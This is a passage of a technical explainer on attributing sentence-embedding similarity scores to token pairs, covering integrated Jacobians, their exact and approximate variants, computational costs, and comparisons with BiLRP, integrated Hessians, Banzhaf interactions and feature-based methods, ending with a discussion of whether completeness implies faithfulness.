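The researchers call the loss modest, because the best changed model scores 85.9 and its standard counterpart scores 87.6, a difference of 1.7 points. But both figures use the cosine, while the pair scores add up to the dot product, with which the changed model scores only 82.6. A user who wants a score together with its exact explanation therefore loses 5.0 points, or 17.3 points with RoBERTa.

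The experiment also doesn't show how much of the loss each change caused, since no model was trained with only one of them. And it covers only one benchmark.

A more serious drawback is that the explanation applies only to the retrained model. A company that wants to know why its existing search system matched two texts would get an exact explanation of a different model's score. Möller and colleagues call this the method's most important limitation, and later developed an approximate version for unmodified models.

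### How many steps the calculation needs

The changed models make it easy to measure numerical accuracy. The pair scores should add up to the similarity score, so any gap between their sum and the similarity score is due to using a finite number of steps.

In the "not good" example, a single step uses only the slopes at the real input, which are −2 for "not" and −1 for "good". This gives pair scores of 2 and 1, which add up to 3 instead of 1. With 50 steps, the scores are 1.02 and 0.02. Moeller and colleagues point out that with one step and a zero reference, their method is the same as an older one, Interaction-CAM, and that one step is the worst possible approximation.

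Real models can need many more steps, depending on the layer where the path begins. Möller and colleagues measured the average error and its standard deviation for models based on all-mpnet-base-v2 and RoBERTa:

| Model | Start of the path | Steps | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | Layer 9 | 50 | 0.005 ± 0.005 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | Layer 7 | 1,000 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | Layers before 7 | 2,500 | Not yet converging |
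| RoBERTa | Input | 2,500 | 0.01 ± 0.01 |

An error of 0.005 is less than 1% of a score like 0.82. However, the researchers couldn't get accurate results at the input for the model with the best similarity scores. Depth alone doesn't explain this, because RoBERTa has just as many layers. In the shallower model based on all-distilroberta-v1, the errors became small after a few steps at every layer.

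The researchers' hardware and software limited them to 2,500 steps. The sum approaches the integral as steps are added, but the number needed for a close approximation isn't known from the theory. Even when the total error is small, individual entries in the matrix can be inaccurate, because errors in different entries can cancel.

For these reasons, most published matrices start from a late layer. This brings back part of the problem with last-layer token tables, because a row labelled "good" in a matrix for layer 9 shows the role of the vector at that position, which also contains information from the surrounding words. The matrix still improves on the last-layer table because it accounts for everything the remaining layers do.

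### What the calculation costs

Integrated gradients need one backward pass at each point on the path. A backward pass works back through the network to calculate the slopes of one output number. An integrated Jacobian needs the slopes of every embedding dimension, so it takes one backward pass per dimension at each point.

A model with 768 dimensions and 50 steps needs 768 × 50 × 2 = 76,800 backward passes for a pair of sentences, compared with 100 for running integrated gradients once on each sentence. The points on the path are independent, so a graphics processor can handle many of them at the same time. If all 50 fit in its memory, 1,536 passes remain, in line with the estimate by Opitz and colleagues of twice the number of dimensions. Starting from a later layer means each pass takes less computation, because it goes back through fewer layers.

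Memory can also be a problem. For a sentence of 20 tokens in the 768-dimensional model, the Jacobian has about 11.8 million entries, which is easy to store. For a passage of 500 tokens in a model with 4,096 numbers per token and per embedding, as in the largest recent search models, it has 8.4 billion entries and needs about 34 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Adding up each token's entries after every backward pass would avoid storing the full Jacobian, but it wouldn't reduce the number of passes.

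A sentence's integrated Jacobian doesn't depend on the sentence it is compared with, so a program can compute the token shares once for each sentence and reuse them. Comparing one query with 100 passages takes 101 of these calculations rather than 200, and the pair scores then require only dot products.

At the chosen layer, Moeller and colleagues insert a short function that replaces the token vectors with the points on the path. The rest of the model's code stays the same.

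### Negative scores and small ones

Möller and colleagues examined the pair scores from the modified all-mpnet-base-v2 for 1,000 examples in the STS benchmark. They found that 38% of the scores were negative when the path started at layer 11, compared with about 5% when it started at the output.

In one of their examples, the word "poorly" reverses the meaning of its sentence. It lowered the similarity in the matrices for layers 7 and 11, but not in the output matrix. The output matrix can therefore fail to show a mismatch that affected the score. This fits the finding that similarity training draws the token vectors within a sentence together. If they all point in roughly the same direction as the sentence embedding, nearly every dot product between token vectors from two similar sentences is positive.

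The negative scores make the matrix harder to summarise. Möller and colleagues sorted the pairs by absolute size and added them up from the largest. The top 5% of pairs came to 77% of the model's score on average, but the standard deviation was 133 percentage points. In some examples the largest scores added up to far more than the total, and in others their sum was negative. To bring the standard deviation below 5%, the researchers had to include at least 78% of all pairs, and for 2% they needed 92%. A picture that shows only the pairs with the largest scores can therefore give a wrong impression of how the model reached its score, even if the value shown for each pair is correct.

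Some users remove the negative scores. Shankar and colleagues compared CLIP's scores with a classic eye-tracking experiment, in which people who heard "the boy will eat" looked at a cake before anyone mentioned it. They set all negative scores to zero and rescaled the rest to add up to 1, explaining that researchers generally regard negative attributions as unreliable. The methods they tried that kept negative values were worse at predicting where people look.

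Once negative scores are discarded, the remaining scores no longer add up to the similarity, and a patch that lowered the similarity looks the same as one that had no effect. That may be acceptable for predicting human gaze, but better gaze prediction doesn't justify discarding negative scores when explaining the model, because agreement with people's eye movements is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

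## Do pair scores work on ordinary models that use cosine similarity?

The pair scores described so far add up to the similarity score only for models retrained with shifted embeddings and a dot product. In *Approximate Attributions for Off-the-Shelf Siamese Transformers*, Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2024) relaxed these conditions by training a shifted model that keeps cosine similarity and by computing matrices of pair scores for unmodified models. For the unmodified models, the scores add up to roughly the similarity score plus one.

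### An exact model with cosine similarity

The new exact model still shifts every embedding so that the padding reference becomes zero, but it compares the shifted embeddings using cosine similarity. A sentence compared with itself therefore scores 1 again, which the dot product didn't guarantee.

The researchers compared four versions of all-mpnet-base-v2 on the test pairs of the STS benchmark. The last column gives the rank correlation between the cosine of the embeddings and the human ratings, multiplied by 100:

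| Version | Shifted embeddings | Trained on the benchmark | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | No | No | 83.4 |
| Trained in the standard way | No | Yes | 87.8 |
| Exact, with cosine | Yes | Yes | 87.5 |
| Exact, with dot product (the 2023 design) | Yes | Yes | 86.0 |

The standard and exact cosine models were trained identically except for the shift, so the shift lowered the score by only 0.3 points. The difference in their prediction errors was not statistically significant.

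The improvement over the 2023 design is larger than it appears in the table, because that model's pair scores explain its weaker dot product, not the cosine similarity behind the 86.0. In the new model, the matrix is meant to explain the same score that reaches 87.5. The loss from using an explainable score therefore falls from about five points to 0.3, at least for this base model. The comparison doesn't include RoBERTa, which lost far more in 2023.

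### When to divide by the lengths

Möller and colleagues gave up cosine similarity in 2023 because it is undefined when an embedding is zero, as the reference's is. They returned to it in 2024, arguing that the calculation never reaches the reference. With N steps, the closest point is 1/N of the way along the path from the reference, and the embedding there generally isn't zero.

That avoids a division by zero, but it doesn't guarantee that the scores add up to the cosine. In an earlier example, one sentence had the token vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the other had (2, 0) twice. Suppose the encoder only averages these vectors and the reference is zero. At a fraction α of the path, the first sentence's embedding is (α, α), which is (0.707, 0.707) when scaled to length 1. Since the scaled embedding is the same at every point, the token shares add up to zero, and so does the matrix, but the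 correct total is 0.707. The same problem affects every linear encoder, because moving away from a zero reference makes the embedding longer without changing its direction.

More steps can make the individual scores worse. Comparing the first sentence with itself gives a cosine of 1, but the matrix has two positive and two negative cells of equal size, which cancel out. The size of each cell is 0.25 with one step, 5.06 with 50 steps and 14.0 with 1,000. The cells grow because the embedding is very short close to the reference, so a small change in one token turns it sharply, and the slopes grow in proportion to 1/α. Real encoders aren't linear, but a smooth encoder is approximately linear close to the reference, so its scores can grow in the same way.

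The solution is to integrate the unscaled embeddings and divide by their final lengths afterwards:

P(s, t) = c(s) · c(t) / (‖e(a)‖ ‖e(b)‖)

As before, c(s) and c(t) are the two tokens' shares of their sentence embeddings. The reference has an embedding of zero, so the shares in each sentence add up to that sentence's embedding, and the pair scores add up to the cosine. This holds for any smooth encoder. In the example, the scores are 0.354, 0.354, 0 and 0, which add up to 0.707. The formulas in the 2024 paper don't specify when to divide by the embedding lengths, but the paper's claim of an exact total is correct if the division comes at the end.

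Because this version treats the lengths as fixed, a word can lower the cosine without getting a negative score. In the example, the token (0, 2) scores 0 with both tokens of the other sentence. But setting that token to zero would raise the cosine from 0.707 to 1, because it turns its sentence's embedding away from the other sentence's.

### Where the extra one comes from

An unmodified model doesn't shift its embeddings, so the terms that involve a reference don't vanish. With a′ and b′ for rows of padding as long as each sentence, the matrix adds up to

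cos(a, b) − cos(a′, b) − cos(a, b′) + cos(a′, b′)

If padding carries no information, its cosine with a real sentence should be close to 0. But the two rows of padding are almost the same text, so their cosine with each other is close to 1. It is exactly 1 if both sentences have the same number of tokens, and can be slightly lower otherwise. This gives the approximation

Σ P(s, t) ≈ cos(a, b) + 1

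For this formula, the program should scale the embedding to length 1 at every point on the path. The path starts from the ordinary embedding of padding, so this scaling causes no problem as long as the embedding stays away from zero. If the program divided by the final lengths instead, the last term would depend on the length of the padding embeddings relative to the sentence embeddings.

Möller and colleagues give an example with two sentences about a dog chasing a cat. In the model with standard training, the sentences have a cosine of 0.703. Their cosines with padding are 0.030 and 0.051, and the two rows of padding have a cosine of 0.987. The matrix should therefore add up to 0.703 − 0.030 − 0.051 + 0.987 = 1.609. In the exact model, the cosine is 0.696 and the other three terms are zero.

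A user can correct the total by computing the three reference terms, but this doesn't correct the individual cells. Suppose two unrelated sentences have the embeddings (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and both rows of padding have the embedding (0, 0, 1). The token shares in each sentence add up to its embedding minus the padding's, which gives (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1). Their dot product is 1, although the cosine similarity of the two sentences is 0. Both paths lead away from the same padding embedding, and this shared movement adds 1 to the matrix total. How the extra 1 is spread over the cells depends on the model, so subtracting an equal amount from each wouldn't reliably correct them.

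Opitz and colleagues package this method in the toolkit *XPLAINSIM*, whose documentation describes the total only as an approximation of the similarity. Their English and German sentences about a dog and a cat have a cosine of 0.82. The formula gives them a total of about 1.82 if padding is neutral for the model and the software doesn't remove the extra 1.

In their later work on CLIP, Moeller and colleagues assume that the cosine between the two references is also close to 0. This is more plausible when one reference is a black picture and the other is a row of padding tokens, because they go through different encoders. But they also use the method to compare two captions or two pictures. Both inputs then have the same reference, so the cosine between the references is 1 and the extra 1 returns. They describe the scores as an approximation and caution against treating them as guaranteed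 to be faithful.

### How close the approximation comes

Möller and colleagues measured the cosine between each sentence in the STS test set and its row of padding, and 85.8% of the values were within 0.1 of zero. Since each pair has two such values, both are this close to zero in 72% to 86% of pairs. The cosine between the two rows of padding was below 0.9 in only 6.7% of cases. Computing these cosines doesn't require gradients, so a program needs little computation to flag the pairs for which padding isn't neutral.

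These results may not apply to other encoders. Tacheny found that e5-base and gte-base give even barely related sentences a cosine near 0.8, and such encoders might also give padding a high cosine with real sentences. If padding had a cosine of 0.7 with both sentences, a pair with a cosine of 0.82 would have a matrix total of 0.82 − 0.7 − 0.7 + 1 = 0.42, instead of the 1.82 it would have if padding had a cosine of 0 with both.

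Even if the total is close to the expected value, the individual scores may be misleading. To check them, the researchers compared approximate matrices from the model with standard training to exact matrices from the shifted cosine model on all the test pairs. At layer 11, the two sets of scores agreed more as the sentences became more similar. For pairs with a similarity above 0.75, the rank correlation averaged 0.81, with a standard deviation of 0.07. For very dissimilar pairs, the two sets did not agree.

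The extra 1 may explain part of this pattern. It makes up 56% of the expected total for a pair with a cosine of 0.8, but 91% for a pair with a cosine of 0.1. The approximation is therefore better suited to explaining why a search engine returned a passage than why it gave another passage a very low score.

Agreement also fell when the path started at an earlier layer. For pairs with a similarity above 0.5, the rank correlation averaged 0.60 at layer 10 and 0.40 at layer 9. This is a practical problem because the approximation works best in the last layers, where each row of the matrix is least specific to its own word. The researchers chose layer 9 for much of their analysis because its scores are informative and don't take too much computation to calculate accurately.

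The largest scores agreed better than the full rankings. A rank correlation weights every token pair equally, including the many pairs with scores near zero, whose order may be mostly noise. The researchers therefore also compared the ten highest-scoring pairs in each matrix, dividing the number of pairs on both lists by the number on at least one list. The result was 0.83 at layer 11, where the lists shared roughly nine of their ten pairs, and 0.60 at layer 8, where they shared roughly seven or eight. For the top three pairs, the values were 0.88 and 0.75.

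These figures don't directly measure the accuracy of the approximation, because the exact matrices come from a different model. The two models had the same training data and settings but may have learned to match words differently, so some of the disagreement could reflect a real difference between them. Comparing two exact models trained from different random starting points would show how much disagreement to expect without any approximation.

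Möller and colleagues recommend the approximate scores for a first look at an unmodified model, and an exact model whenever the explanation has to be reliable. Getting reliable explanations from a search system already in use would therefore mean replacing its embedding model. They suggest training large models with shifted embeddings from the start, which would avoid the need for a replacement.

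### Positive scores above the maximum

The scores in a matrix must add up to the cosine similarity, which can't exceed 1. The positive scores alone can add up to more than 1 if negative scores offset them.

This can happen even when a sentence is compared with itself. Suppose its embedding is (1, 0), and its two tokens have the shares (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1). The matrix is:

| | First token | Second token |
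|---|---|---|
| First token | 1.25 | −0.75 |
| Second token | −0.75 | 1.25 |

The positive scores add up to 2.5 and the negative scores to −1.5, which gives the correct total of 1. The negative scores arise because the two tokens move the embedding in partly opposite directions. They can't indicate a conflict between the texts, because the texts are identical.

Möller and colleagues summed the positive and negative scores separately for each sentence pair in the STS test set. In the exact model, the positive sum sometimes exceeded 1. In the unmodified model, where the extra 1 raises the maximum total to about 2, the positive sum exceeded that maximum much more often. They suggest that models may give matching words too much weight and then compensate with negative scores for unrelated word pairs. They also rarely found clear negative scores for contradictory words. Even in an exact matrix,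 a negative score is therefore weak evidence that the model detected a difference in meaning.

It isn't clear why the unmodified model exceeds its maximum more often. The approximation could be the cause, or the model could really assign such large contributions. Training could also be the cause, because the exact model was trained on the benchmark's rated pairs and the unmodified one wasn't. Using the model with standard training instead would have removed this difference.

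Adding up the scores for each word removes some of the cancellation. In the small example, each row adds up to 0.5, a reasonable split of a similarity of 1 between two tokens, but the sums no longer show which tokens matched. In real models, even these sums can be large. Opitz and colleagues used an unmodified search model and added up each passage word's scores over all the words in a query. The totals for content words ranged from −0.46 to 1.70, so at least one word's total exceeded 1, the highest possible cosine.

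## How do other methods divide the same score?

Integrated Jacobians assign each token a share of its sentence's embedding, and the score of a token pair is the dot product of the two tokens' shares. Other methods calculate the shares by a different rule, or mask words and measure how the similarity changes. Some methods explain the score by topics or aspects of meaning instead of tokens.

### Slopes at a single point

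The simplest alternative is called Hessian × Product. A Hessian is a table of second derivatives, and the method multiplies the mixed second derivative for two input numbers by the numbers themselves:

Rᵢⱼ = aᵢ bⱼ × ∂²f/∂aᵢ∂bⱼ

For a bi-encoder that uses the dot product, this method gives the same result as integrated Jacobians with a zero reference and a single step. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020) show in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* that the scores add up to the dot product if multiplying the input by any positive number multiplies the embedding by the same number. The slopes are then constant between zero and the real input, so one step is enough. Networks made of rectifiers, which replace negative numbers with zero, scale this way if they have no biases (added constants).

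Transformers generally don't have it. Gradients in deep networks also become larger and more erratic with each added layer, which makes the scores noisy.

### Passing the score back through the layers

Eberle and colleagues developed BiLRP to reduce this noise. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which takes an output value, divides it among the neurons in the layer below, and repeats this until it reaches the input. For a rectifier layer, neuron j receives

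Rⱼ = Σₖ [ aⱼ ρ(wⱼₖ) / Σᵢ aᵢ ρ(wᵢₖ) ] × Rₖ, with ρ(w) = w + γ max(0, w)

Here aⱼ is the neuron's activity, wⱼₖ is the weight of its connection to neuron k in the layer above, and Rₖ is the amount k passes down. The setting γ amplifies positive contributions. Suppose a neuron has inputs of 2 and 1 with weights of 1 and −1, so its output is 1. With γ = 0, the inputs receive 2 and −1. With γ = 0.5, they receive 1.5 and −0.5, which also add up to 1.

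BiLRP runs this procedure once for each embedding dimension in each sentence. Every token then has a vector r with one number per dimension, and the score of a pair is

P(s, t) = r(s) · r(t)

This has the same form as integrated Jacobians, with r in place of the share c. If both texts go through the small neuron above, the pair scores are 4, −2, −2 and 1 with γ = 0, and 2.25, −0.75, −0.75 and 0.25 with γ = 0.5. Both sets add up to the similarity of 1, but the scores in the second cancel much less.

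Eberle and colleagues prove that the scores add up to the dot product for rectifier networks without biases, and that BiLRP with γ = 0 is the same as Hessian × Product. To compare the two methods, they trained a network to count matching digits in two six-digit sequences, a task where the correct explanation is known. Hessian × Product found most of the matches but also gave negative scores to unrelated digits. BiLRP with γ = 0.09 largely removed these negative scores and came closer to the correct explanation.

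Because of the extra weight, BiLRP lacks implementation invariance, one of the properties that integrated gradients guarantee. The neuron above calculates a₁ − a₂, and a network that calculates 2a₁ − a₁ − a₂ always gives the same output. With γ = 0.5, however, the second network's inputs receive 1.33 and −0.33 instead of 1.5 and −0.5.

### Rules for transformers

Vasileiou and Eberle adapted BiLRP to text models. Three parts of a transformer needed their own rules:

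- **Attention:** The rule treats the weights with which tokens mix as constants, although the model computes them from the tokens.
- **Layer normalisation:** This step subtracts the mean of a vector's numbers and divides by their spread. The rule treats the spread as a constant.
- **GeLU:** This is a smooth relative of the rectifier. The rule passes relevance back in proportion to the activity.

Layer normalisation, like cosine similarity, hardly responds to a vector's length, so multiplying each input by its gradient gives attributions that leave out most of the score. Treating the standard deviation in layer normalisation as a constant preserves the total, except for a gap caused by biases, which the method can't assign to any token.

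BiLRP's attention rule leaves out the effect a word has on the score by changing how much attention other words receive. Integrated Jacobians include this effect. All other layers use γ = 0, so only these special rules distinguish the transformer version of BiLRP from Hessian × Product, which it outperformed in tests on text.

BiLRP needs one backward pass per embedding dimension for each sentence. Integrated Jacobians with 50 steps need 50 times as many. Vasileiou and Eberle reported in 2024 that explaining a sentence pair took about two minutes for a model with 768 dimensions on a P100, an older graphics processor. Eberle and colleagues reduced the computation for image models by randomly projecting the output to 100 dimensions, but the scores then explain the similarity of the projected vectors rather than the original ones.

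### Interactions within a text

None of these tables has a cell for two words in the same sentence, such as "not" and "good". Integrated Hessians do have one. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, start from the fact that a token's integrated-gradients score is itself a function of all the inputs. Integrated gradients can therefore divide that score again, which shows how much input j contributed to the importance of input i. For two different inputs, the result is

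Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′)(xⱼ − xⱼ′) ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ × ∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

Each input also has a score with itself, which is its integrated-gradients score minus its interactions with the other inputs. All the scores in the table add up to f(x) − f(x′).

Janizek and colleagues illustrate the benefit of integrated Hessians with a function that is high when exactly one of two inputs is on, such as x + y − 2xy. The output is 0 at both (0, 0) and (1, 1), and integrated gradients give each input 0 at both points. At (1, 1), integrated Hessians give each input an interaction of 0.5 with itself and −0.5 with the other input, which shows that two effects cancel. Applying the method to a film-review classifier based on DistilBERT, they found a positive interaction between "not" and "bad" in "this movie was not bad".

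The method also works on cross-encoders, but the total then includes interactions within each text and of tokens with themselves, so the interactions between the two texts don't add up to the similarity score on their own.

The method needs second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in a rectifier network, so Janizek and colleagues replace each rectifier with a smooth approximation when they compute the explanation. This requires no retraining. The table can also be very large. For example, two ten-token sentences with 768 numbers per token have 15,360 inputs and almost 236 million ordered pairs of inputs, before the scores are summed for each pair of tokens.

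### Masking sets of tokens

Methods from cooperative game theory need no slopes at all. They treat the tokens as players in a team and the model's output as the team's result, then compare the results of many different teams. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, apply this idea to models such as CLIP, which compare images with captions. Their method, FIXLIP, masks random sets of image patches and caption tokens and records the similarity ν(M) for each set M of tokens left visible. It then looks for the scores e that best fit

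ν(M) ≈ e₀ + Σ eᵢ + Σ eᵢⱼ

where the sums cover the single tokens and pairs in M. With n tokens in total, a set counts in the fit with weight p^|M| (1 − p)^(n−|M|), which is its probability if each token stays visible with probability p. At p = 0.5 all sets count equally. A higher p favours nearly complete inputs, which resemble what the model saw in training. The pair scores eᵢⱼ are known as weighted Banzhaf interactions. Shapley interactions, a better-known alternative, weight the sets differently.

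The result is the best fit of this form, but it needn't match the model exactly on the full input. The invented encoder for "not good" and "bad" shows this. Only two of the eight subsets of its three words have a non-zero similarity. "Good" with "bad" gives −1, and all three words together give 1. The table compares the scores under each method. For BiLRP, the factor (1 − 2 × not) is held constant, as an attention weight would be under the attention rule.

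| Method | "not" and "bad" | "good" and "bad" | "not" and "good" | Total of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Jacobians | 1 | 0 | No cell | 1 |
| Hessian × Product | 2 | 1 | No cell | 3 |
| BiLRP | 0 | 1 | No cell | 1 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.44 | −0.06 | 0.44 | 1 |
| Weighted Banzhaf, p = 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Weighted Banzhaf, p = 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.95 |

The last three totals include scores for single words, and the Banzhaf totals also include the constant e₀. Integrated Jacobians and BiLRP both reach the correct total for the same pair, but one gives all of it to "not" and the other gives all of it to "good", so a correct total does not determine how the score is divided among the words.

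FIXLIP needs many masked inputs, but using separate encoders for images and captions reduces the computation. The program can encode each masked image and caption once, then compare every image with every caption. About 1,450 masked versions of each are enough to produce the 2.1 million similarity scores that Baniecki and colleagues used per explanation. This shortcut made running the model more than 20 times faster and the whole procedure about five times faster. It would also work for a text bi-encoder, but not for a cross-encoder, which would have to process each combination separately.

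The number of pairs is another limit. 196 image patches and 30 caption tokens form 25,425 pairs, so the researchers either keep only the 72 tokens with the largest individual scores or fit only the pairs that link image and text.

### Masking compared with gradients

Baniecki and colleagues compared FIXLIP with the gradient method that Moeller and colleagues developed for CLIP, which they call XCLIP. One test combined four pictures into a single image and named between one and four of the objects in the caption. A method scored well if its positive scores linked each word with the right picture and its negative scores linked it with the others. The averages over 500 inputs were:

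| Method | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values for single tokens | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| XCLIP | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIXLIP, Banzhaf with p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| FIXLIP, Shapley interactions | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

Single-token scores fell as the number of objects grew, because they can't show which word belongs with which picture. XCLIP did best with two or more objects. However, the test assumes that CLIP matches words with the right pictures, so a method that accurately showed a mistake by CLIP would lose points.

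FIXLIP did better in a second test with 1,000 images and captions. For every possible number of tokens, the researchers used each explanation to pick the sets with the highest and lowest predicted similarity, then ran the model on both. The gap between the two scores was larger for FIXLIP than for XCLIP. FIXLIP's ranking of randomly masked inputs was also closer to the model's than those of the other methods, whose rank correlations were around 0.5.

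FIXLIP has an advantage in both comparisons because it fits its scores to the similarities of masked inputs, and the tests measure how well it predicts such similarities. XCLIP divides up only the part of the score that depends on both inputs together, and has no terms for single tokens or for pairs within the caption or the image. Baniecki and colleagues give these missing terms as the likely reason for its weaker results. The comparison favours FIXLIP for predicting how the score changes when tokens are removed, and XCLIP for showing which word goes with which part of a crowded image.

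### Finding the words that differ

A user may care more about the one detail that sets two texts apart than about what makes them similar. In *Explainable Semantic Textual Similarity via Dissimilar Span Detection*, Lozano, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) turned this into the task of finding where corresponding phrases in two sentences differ in meaning. In "It was restored in the 1980s" and "It was destroyed in the eighties", only the verbs differ in meaning, because the dates refer to the same decade.

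Their dataset has 1,000 English sentence pairs with 1,296 marked phrase pairs, half of which differ in meaning. A language model rewrote phrases in existing sentences, and people labelled and corrected the results. Six annotators new to the task marked 100 of the pairs again. Their agreement averaged 0.74 on where a phrase begins and ends and 0.87 on whether the meanings differ, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

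Three of the methods explain an embedding model's score:

- **LIME** removes random words and fits a simple model that predicts the effect on the score from the words that are missing.
- **SHAP** estimates Shapley values, which average a word's effect over many sets of other words.
- **Replacement**, the researchers' own method, copies every phrase from the first sentence into every position in the second and measures how much the similarity rises.

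Suppose the sentences are "the bird flies fast over the hill" and "the car rides fast over the hill", with a similarity of 0.6. Replacing "the car rides" with "the bird flies" makes them identical, so each of the three replaced words is credited with a gain of 0.4. For every word, the method keeps the best gain for each phrase length and combines them as

(1/n) Σᵢ gainᵢ / i

where i is the length of the phrase and n is the number of lengths. Gains from short phrases count more because they say more about the individual word. All three methods mark the words whose score passes a threshold.

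Lozano and colleagues also tested language models with four worked examples in the prompt, and small models that they trained on the dataset. The table gives the best version of each method, with F1 as the measure of agreement with the human labels:

| Method | F1, all pairs | F1, pairs with a difference | F1, pairs without one | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.463 | 0.223 | 0.782 | 1,982 |
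| SHAP | 0.366 | 0.131 | 0.434 | 44 |
| Replacement, small embedding model | 0.469 | 0.423 | 0.529 | 11 |
| Replacement, large embedding model | 0.547 | 0.459 | 0.666 | 611 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.750 | 0.640 | 0.895 | 338 |
| RoBERTa trained on the task | 0.690 | 0.574 | 0.838 | 1 |
| Mark nothing | 0.429 | 0 | 1 | – |
| Mark every word missing from the other sentence | 0.311 | 0.542 | 0.003 | – |

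LIME did only slightly better overall than marking nothing, and SHAP did worse. On the pairs that contain a difference, marking every new word beat all three explanation methods, although it marked nearly every harmless paraphrase too. LIME and SHAP used different embedding models, so the gap between them may not be due to the methods alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and current language models would probably score higher.

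Despite these results, LIME and SHAP may still be faithful to the embedding models. If a model gives almost the same embedding to "restored" and "destroyed", a faithful explanation of its score won't highlight those words. Lozano and colleagues similarly note that such methods depend on how sensitive the model is to differences in meaning. Claude and the trained RoBERTa, by contrast, don't use the embedding model, so they explain the texts rather than the score.

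The differences that the replacement method marks can still help identify paraphrases. On a set of deceptively similar sentence pairs, the researchers accepted a pair as a paraphrase only if its cosine similarity was high enough and the replacement method found no difference. Accuracy rose from 0.720 to 0.808 with one embedding model and from 0.795 to 0.868 with another.

### Groups of dimensions with a meaning

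A dot product can also be divided by blocks of dimensions. If each block of an embedding stands for one aspect of meaning, the score is a sum over aspects g:

cos(u, v) = Σ_g (u_g · v_g) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Suppose two sentences both have (2, 1) in a block for concepts, but one has (1, 0) and the other has (0, 1) in a block for number. Their cosine similarity is 5/6, or about 0.83, and all of it comes from the concept block.

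Opitz and colleagues describe how S3BERT, the model that separated "two men" from "three men", learns such blocks. Its developers represent each sentence as a graph of its meaning, with parts for negation, number and who does what to whom. For each aspect, they compare the relevant parts of two graphs and train one block of the embedding so that the block's similarity matches the result. They leave one block free for everything the aspects don't cover, and a second training goal keeps the overall similarity close to that of the original model.

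After training, the explanation takes almost no compute, and its parts add up exactly to the score. Whether the "negation" block measures negation depends on how well the training worked. Opitz and colleagues point out that the numbers inside a block have no meaning of their own, so readers can interpret only the similarity between two blocks.

Other models make each dimension readable by using it to hold the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the text is about sports. Each term in the dot product then corresponds to one question. These embeddings don't yet seem to match ordinary ones in quality, probably because it is hard to find a set of questions that suits all kinds of text.

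### Features that a query and a document share

Sparse autoencoders, which split an embedding into features, can name shared topics without retraining the embedding model. But something that matters for a search, such as what a document could be used for, may not appear as a clear feature. Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Xetrieval*, try to bring such features out in four steps:

1. A language model writes three texts about each training document: a summary, a description of its purpose, and a list of questions it answers.
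2. For each type of text, a small network learns to predict the text's embedding from the document's embedding. The language model is then no longer needed for new documents.
3. A sparse autoencoder learns features from queries, documents and the written texts, and a language model gives each feature a short description.
4. The explanation lists the features that are active in the query and also in either the document's embedding or one of its three predicted versions.

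In one example, the query is about Karl Marx's account of profit and the passage discusses surplus value. An ordinary sparse autoencoder found only general shared features, such as explanations of economic theory. Xetrieval also listed "Surplus value and capitalist profit". That feature was active only in a predicted version of the passage's embedding, but the search model's score depends on the original embedding alone.

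Cai and colleagues therefore tested whether the listed features affect the real score. They removed the features' directions from the original document embedding and recomputed its cosine with the query. The cosine fell on all seven datasets, and by more on average than when they removed the same number of features found by the ordinary autoencoder. Keeping only the selected directions raised the cosine. Removing or keeping features that were active in the document but not shared with the query had the opposite effects.

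This is evidence that the directions matter to the score, but weaker evidence that their descriptions are right, because removing directions that the document shares with the query tends to lower the cosine, whatever they are called. The descriptions need a separate test. In one, a language model had to predict from a description which texts activate the feature, and Xetrieval's descriptions did better than the ordinary autoencoder's. Unlike a pair attribution matrix, the list doesn't divide the score, because it has no amounts that add up to the cosine. It also doesn't show which words activated a feature.

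## Does adding up to the score make an attribution faithful?

In 2023, Möller and colleagues introduced integrated Jacobians and argued that the pair scores are "provably correct" because they sum exactly to the model's output. They concluded that the matrix faithfully shows which aspects of the two texts are important for that output.

There is a good case that adding up to the similarity score makes attributions faithful. They are computed from the model's own gradients, through every layer between the start of the path and the output, rather than from a simpler model fitted to imitate it. If the attribution for one token pair is too high, others must be too low to offset it. With the exact models, users can also check that the attributions add up to the score, which they can't do with a table of token cosines.

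However, the proof is about the total, and faithfulness depends on the individual entries.

### Many matrices with the same total

The matrix for the two cooking sentences has 30 entries, which should add up to 0.95. Someone could fill in 29 of them at random and still get the right total by adjusting the last one. They could also set every entry to the same value, about 0.03.

The same trick works for single tokens. Giving every token an equal part of the score satisfies completeness, linearity, symmetry and implementation invariance. It violates only the sensitivity axiom, because a token the model ignores gets as much as any other. The connection between the attributions and the model therefore depends heavily on the dummy axiom, the rule that unused inputs get zero.

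Even with that rule, many methods remain. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* combines completeness, linearity and dummy with a fourth axiom, which requires that no input get a negative score if the output never falls as the inputs move from the reference to their real values. The methods that satisfy all four axioms are those that add up slopes along a path on which no input reverses direction, and weighted averages of such methods.

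The paths can disagree badly. In the invented encoder from before, the embedding is (good − bad)(1 − 2 × not), and "not good" has a similarity of 1 with "bad". Changing the path changes the matrix:

| Path from the empty text to "not good" | "not" and "bad" | "good" and "bad" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both words together, in a straight line | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First "not", then "good" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
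| First "good", then "not" | 2 | −1 | 1 |

All three paths satisfy the four axioms, but they differ in which word accounts for the similarity, and even in whether "good" raises or lowers it.

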